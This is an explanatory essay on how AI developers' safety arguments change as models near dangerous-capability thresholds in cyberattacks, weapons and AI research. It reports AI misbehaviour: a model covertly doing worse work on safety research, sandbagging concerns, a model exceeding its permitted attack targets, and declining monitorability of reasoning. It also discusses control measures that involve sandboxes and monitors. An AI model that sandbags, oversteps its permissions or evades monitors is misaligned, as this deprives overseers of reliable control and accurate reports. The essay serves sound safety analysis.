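Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 under a lower standard of protection than Opus 4. An inability argument can therefore stop holding for a company's best model while the company still relies on it for its other models.

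OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had some of the protections ready because it had said in June what it would do as its models approached the High level.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Astra's case moved much faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

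The confirmation came within a month, after Astra broke through a browser's defences. *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the model also found and exploited unknown flaws in the core of an operating system. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the model had been paused since August, but OpenAI's announcement describes a narrower pause on work that didn't meet its controls.

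Google's margin had been shrinking for about a year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed the company's alert threshold but completed none of 13 simulated attacks. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had solved all 12 simulated attacks, up from five for the previous generation, and that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level.

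The method that gives an upper bound after a run of failures also gives a lower bound after a run of successes. If the 12 attacks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% lower bound on the share that Argon can solve would be

$$0.05^{1/12} \approx 78\%$$

Argon's perfect score means that Google can no longer cite failure on this test as evidence that the model wouldn't give real attackers the help described in Google's threshold. The score doesn't prove that Argon would give that help, because evaluators probably didn't choose the test's tasks at random, and a real target may have defences and staff that a simulation lacks.

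### What Google could still rule out

Google DeepMind also could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for biology. But for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, it ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached even the lower-tier thresholds. Those thresholds cover less severe harm, so a model below them should also be below the critical level.

Developers often treat the four kinds of weapon as one category. If Google had done so here, its doubts about biology would have forced it to drop three claims it still considered sound. Materials may explain part of the difference, because a nuclear weapon needs material that no chatbot can supply. An attacker could get help from a model that knows a lot of physics and still be far from having a weapon. But this argument depends on governments continuing to guard the material.

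The three surviving claims also depend on Argon not having deliberately underperformed. It passed almost all of Google's stealth and situational-awareness challenges, so its failures on weapons tests are weaker evidence of inability than the same failures by an older model would be. Google DeepMind's report does consider deliberate underperformance in its weapons assessment.

### AI research

The two companies reached different conclusions about AI research within a month of each other. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

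In February 2026, Anthropic said that its best model was far from automating research, based mainly on a survey of its staff. By August, it was less sure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's August report also described signs that AI was accelerating research, and METR later said that the report had understated them.

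On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

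Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. That gives more warning than Google's similar threshold, which a model can reach only after the acceleration has happened. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. As a result, readers can't judge whether the company should have reached its conclusion sooner.

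### Signs that an argument is running out

A saturated test is the easiest sign to notice. Transformer gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023, on which models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, lasted even less time. It came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that experts managed with internet access. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

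When a test saturates, the developer can switch to a harder one, as Google did when it came to rely on simulated attacks for Gemini 3 Pro. The switch extended the inability argument by eleven months. A developer that switches tests should assume the new one won't last long either, and start work on the next argument at the same time.

Once a model saturates the tests, most of the remaining evidence is expert opinion. Expert judgement counts as evidence, but a reviewer can't rerun it, and people who want to release the model may be more easily persuaded by it. One way to check the argument is to remove every expert opinion and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. If it doesn't, the developer is already relying on judgement that is much harder to verify than a test result.

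Changes in the wording of a company's own reports can also be a sign that the argument is weakening. In June, Anthropic called its judgement on novel weapons "much less clear" than it had been for earlier models. Its August report raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader who sees only the latest verdict, "below the threshold", would miss the trend.

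### Why developers act on "cannot rule out"

A developer that says a model has *crossed* a threshold claims to have evidence that the model has the dangerous ability. If the developer says it *cannot rule out* that the model has crossed the threshold, it claims only that its evidence doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. This weaker claim is enough to end an inability argument, because the developer has the burden of proof. Later tests could still show that the model lacks the ability.

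Acting on the second statement makes sense because safeguards usually cost much less than the harm. Suppose that a model with the ability would cause $2 billion of expected harm if released without extra safeguards, that the safeguards would prevent half of this, and that they would cost $20 million. They are worth adding if the chance $p$ that the model has the ability satisfies

$$p \times \$1\ \text{billion} > \$20\ \text{million}, \quad \text{so } p > 2\%$$

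A developer that waited to act until it thought the model was probably dangerous would wait far too long. If its only option were to withhold the model, at a cost of $800 million, and this would prevent all of the harm, withholding would be justified only if the chance that the model was dangerous were above 40%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why being unable to rule out dangerous capabilities is a good reason to add filters and security but a weaker reason to cancel a product.

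Confirmation also takes time. OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out that rating, and its staff were using the model in the meantime. If OpenAI had waited for proof before changing its controls, staff might have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under the old ones.

The trigger still depends on how sure a developer has to be before it rules out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Google wanted "reasonable confidence" but didn't give a number. If one company requires 80% confidence and another requires 99%, they could reach opposite conclusions from identical results, and the less careful company's model would appear safer.

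### What the successor arguments need

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the argument would shift from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to a claim that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. Developers can make this kind of claim in three main ways, which they usually combine.

A developer that relies on safeguards against misuse accepts that the model could help an attacker, but argues that attackers can't get that help. Its filters must recognise dangerous requests (coverage) and withstand attempts to get round them (robustness), which Google DeepMind tests separately. The model's weights must also be secure. If the developer turns the safeguards off for some users, it has to rely on its vetting of those users instead. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Argon went first to selected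 cyber defenders with the safeguards off. Each defender must then keep attackers from getting its access.

The developer of an open-weight model can't use this argument. Once its inability argument fails, almost the only argument left is that attackers already have something as good. Moonshot argued this for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

One replacement argument relies on limiting what the model can reach, to guard against the model's own behaviour. Shlegeris compares this approach to that of a bank, which expects some tellers to be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. The developer restricts the model's access to networks and tools, monitors what it does, and has testers play the part of a model trying to defeat these measures. The developer has to show that the model can't break out of its restricted environment, evade the monitor, or do irreversible damage before somebody responds.

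These premises are hardest to support for the models that need them. For example, a model that OpenAI rates Critical for hacking may well be able to break out of a sandbox. InfoQ also notes that the system card rating Astra Critical reported a substantial decline in how well monitors could spot problems from Astra's written reasoning.

*Evidence of good behaviour.* The developer argues that the model could cause harm but won't. OpenAI used difficult or impossible tasks to test whether its models would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the developer also has to show that the tests resemble real use and that the model didn't behave well just because it suspected a test. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model at release, then reported two months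 later that it had been covertly doing worse work on some safety research. Both findings can be true, because a model can respect one kind of limit and not another. This evidence also doesn't address theft, since a thief could retrain the model to behave differently.

### Inability claims inside the new arguments

All three arguments still rely on some inability claims. The most obvious ones determine what the safeguards have to cover. Google needs its strongest filters only for biology and cyberattacks, partly because it can still argue that Argon is unable to give much help with nuclear weapons. If that claim were false, those filters would leave out a dangerous capability.

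Other inability arguments concern safeguards, such as the claim that a model can't evade a particular monitor. These claims are narrower than the claim that the model can't cause a catastrophe, and the developer has more control over whether they stay true. When its model improves, the developer can strengthen a monitor or remove a tool, but it can't make a virus harder to build. It still has to deal with underelicitation and sandbagging.

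A developer should write the replacement argument before needing it. Anthropic (2025) did this with its pilot report on sabotage, which it prepared as practice for models that would cross its next threshold for AI research. It had judged that Opus 4 was below that threshold, so the report was "not currently load-bearing". METR could therefore review the argument, and Anthropic could correct it, while no release depended on the result. By contrast, OpenAI had less than a month between announcing its doubts about Astra and releasing it.

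### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

A developer can also keep using an inability argument by changing what the model must be unable to do. Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 and judged the next month that Mythos 5 was below it. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August as Astra came close to the Critical level. Google's change was less noticeable. Its September 2025 framework listed misalignment among its critical levels, though only as an exploratory category. The April 2026 version instead has a lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness, and Argon may have reached it six months later.

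The developers have reasonable explanations for these revisions. OpenAI wrote its first framework in December 2023, "well before models approached" these levels, and developers have probably learned from experience since then. Google published its first framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026. Some revisions add restrictions. In the September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation and said it had drawn on lessons from using earlier versions. Lower tiers can also prompt precautions that a single high threshold would not.

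OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence against the most cynical view. The company rated the model Critical while it was already rewriting its rules, although it could have waited for a more convenient definition.

Even so, the timing of Anthropic's change is a problem whatever the company intended, because Mythos 5 might have reached the threshold under the old wording. People who have just seen a model's results will also find it hard to judge new wording without thinking about what it would mean for that model.

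Vague thresholds cause a similar problem even when nobody rewords them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, says that Google's two tiers for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and calls for a clearer distinction. If the boundary is unclear, a company could decide which tier applies after seeing the results. The critique also notes that the framework promises to involve outsiders only "as needed".

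When a developer changes a threshold, it should judge its next major model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. This would distinguish most clarifications from most changes that weaken the threshold. If the results agree, the change made no difference to that model. If the model is below only the new threshold, the developer should apply the protections the old one required until outside reviewers have seen the evidence and accepted the reason for the change.
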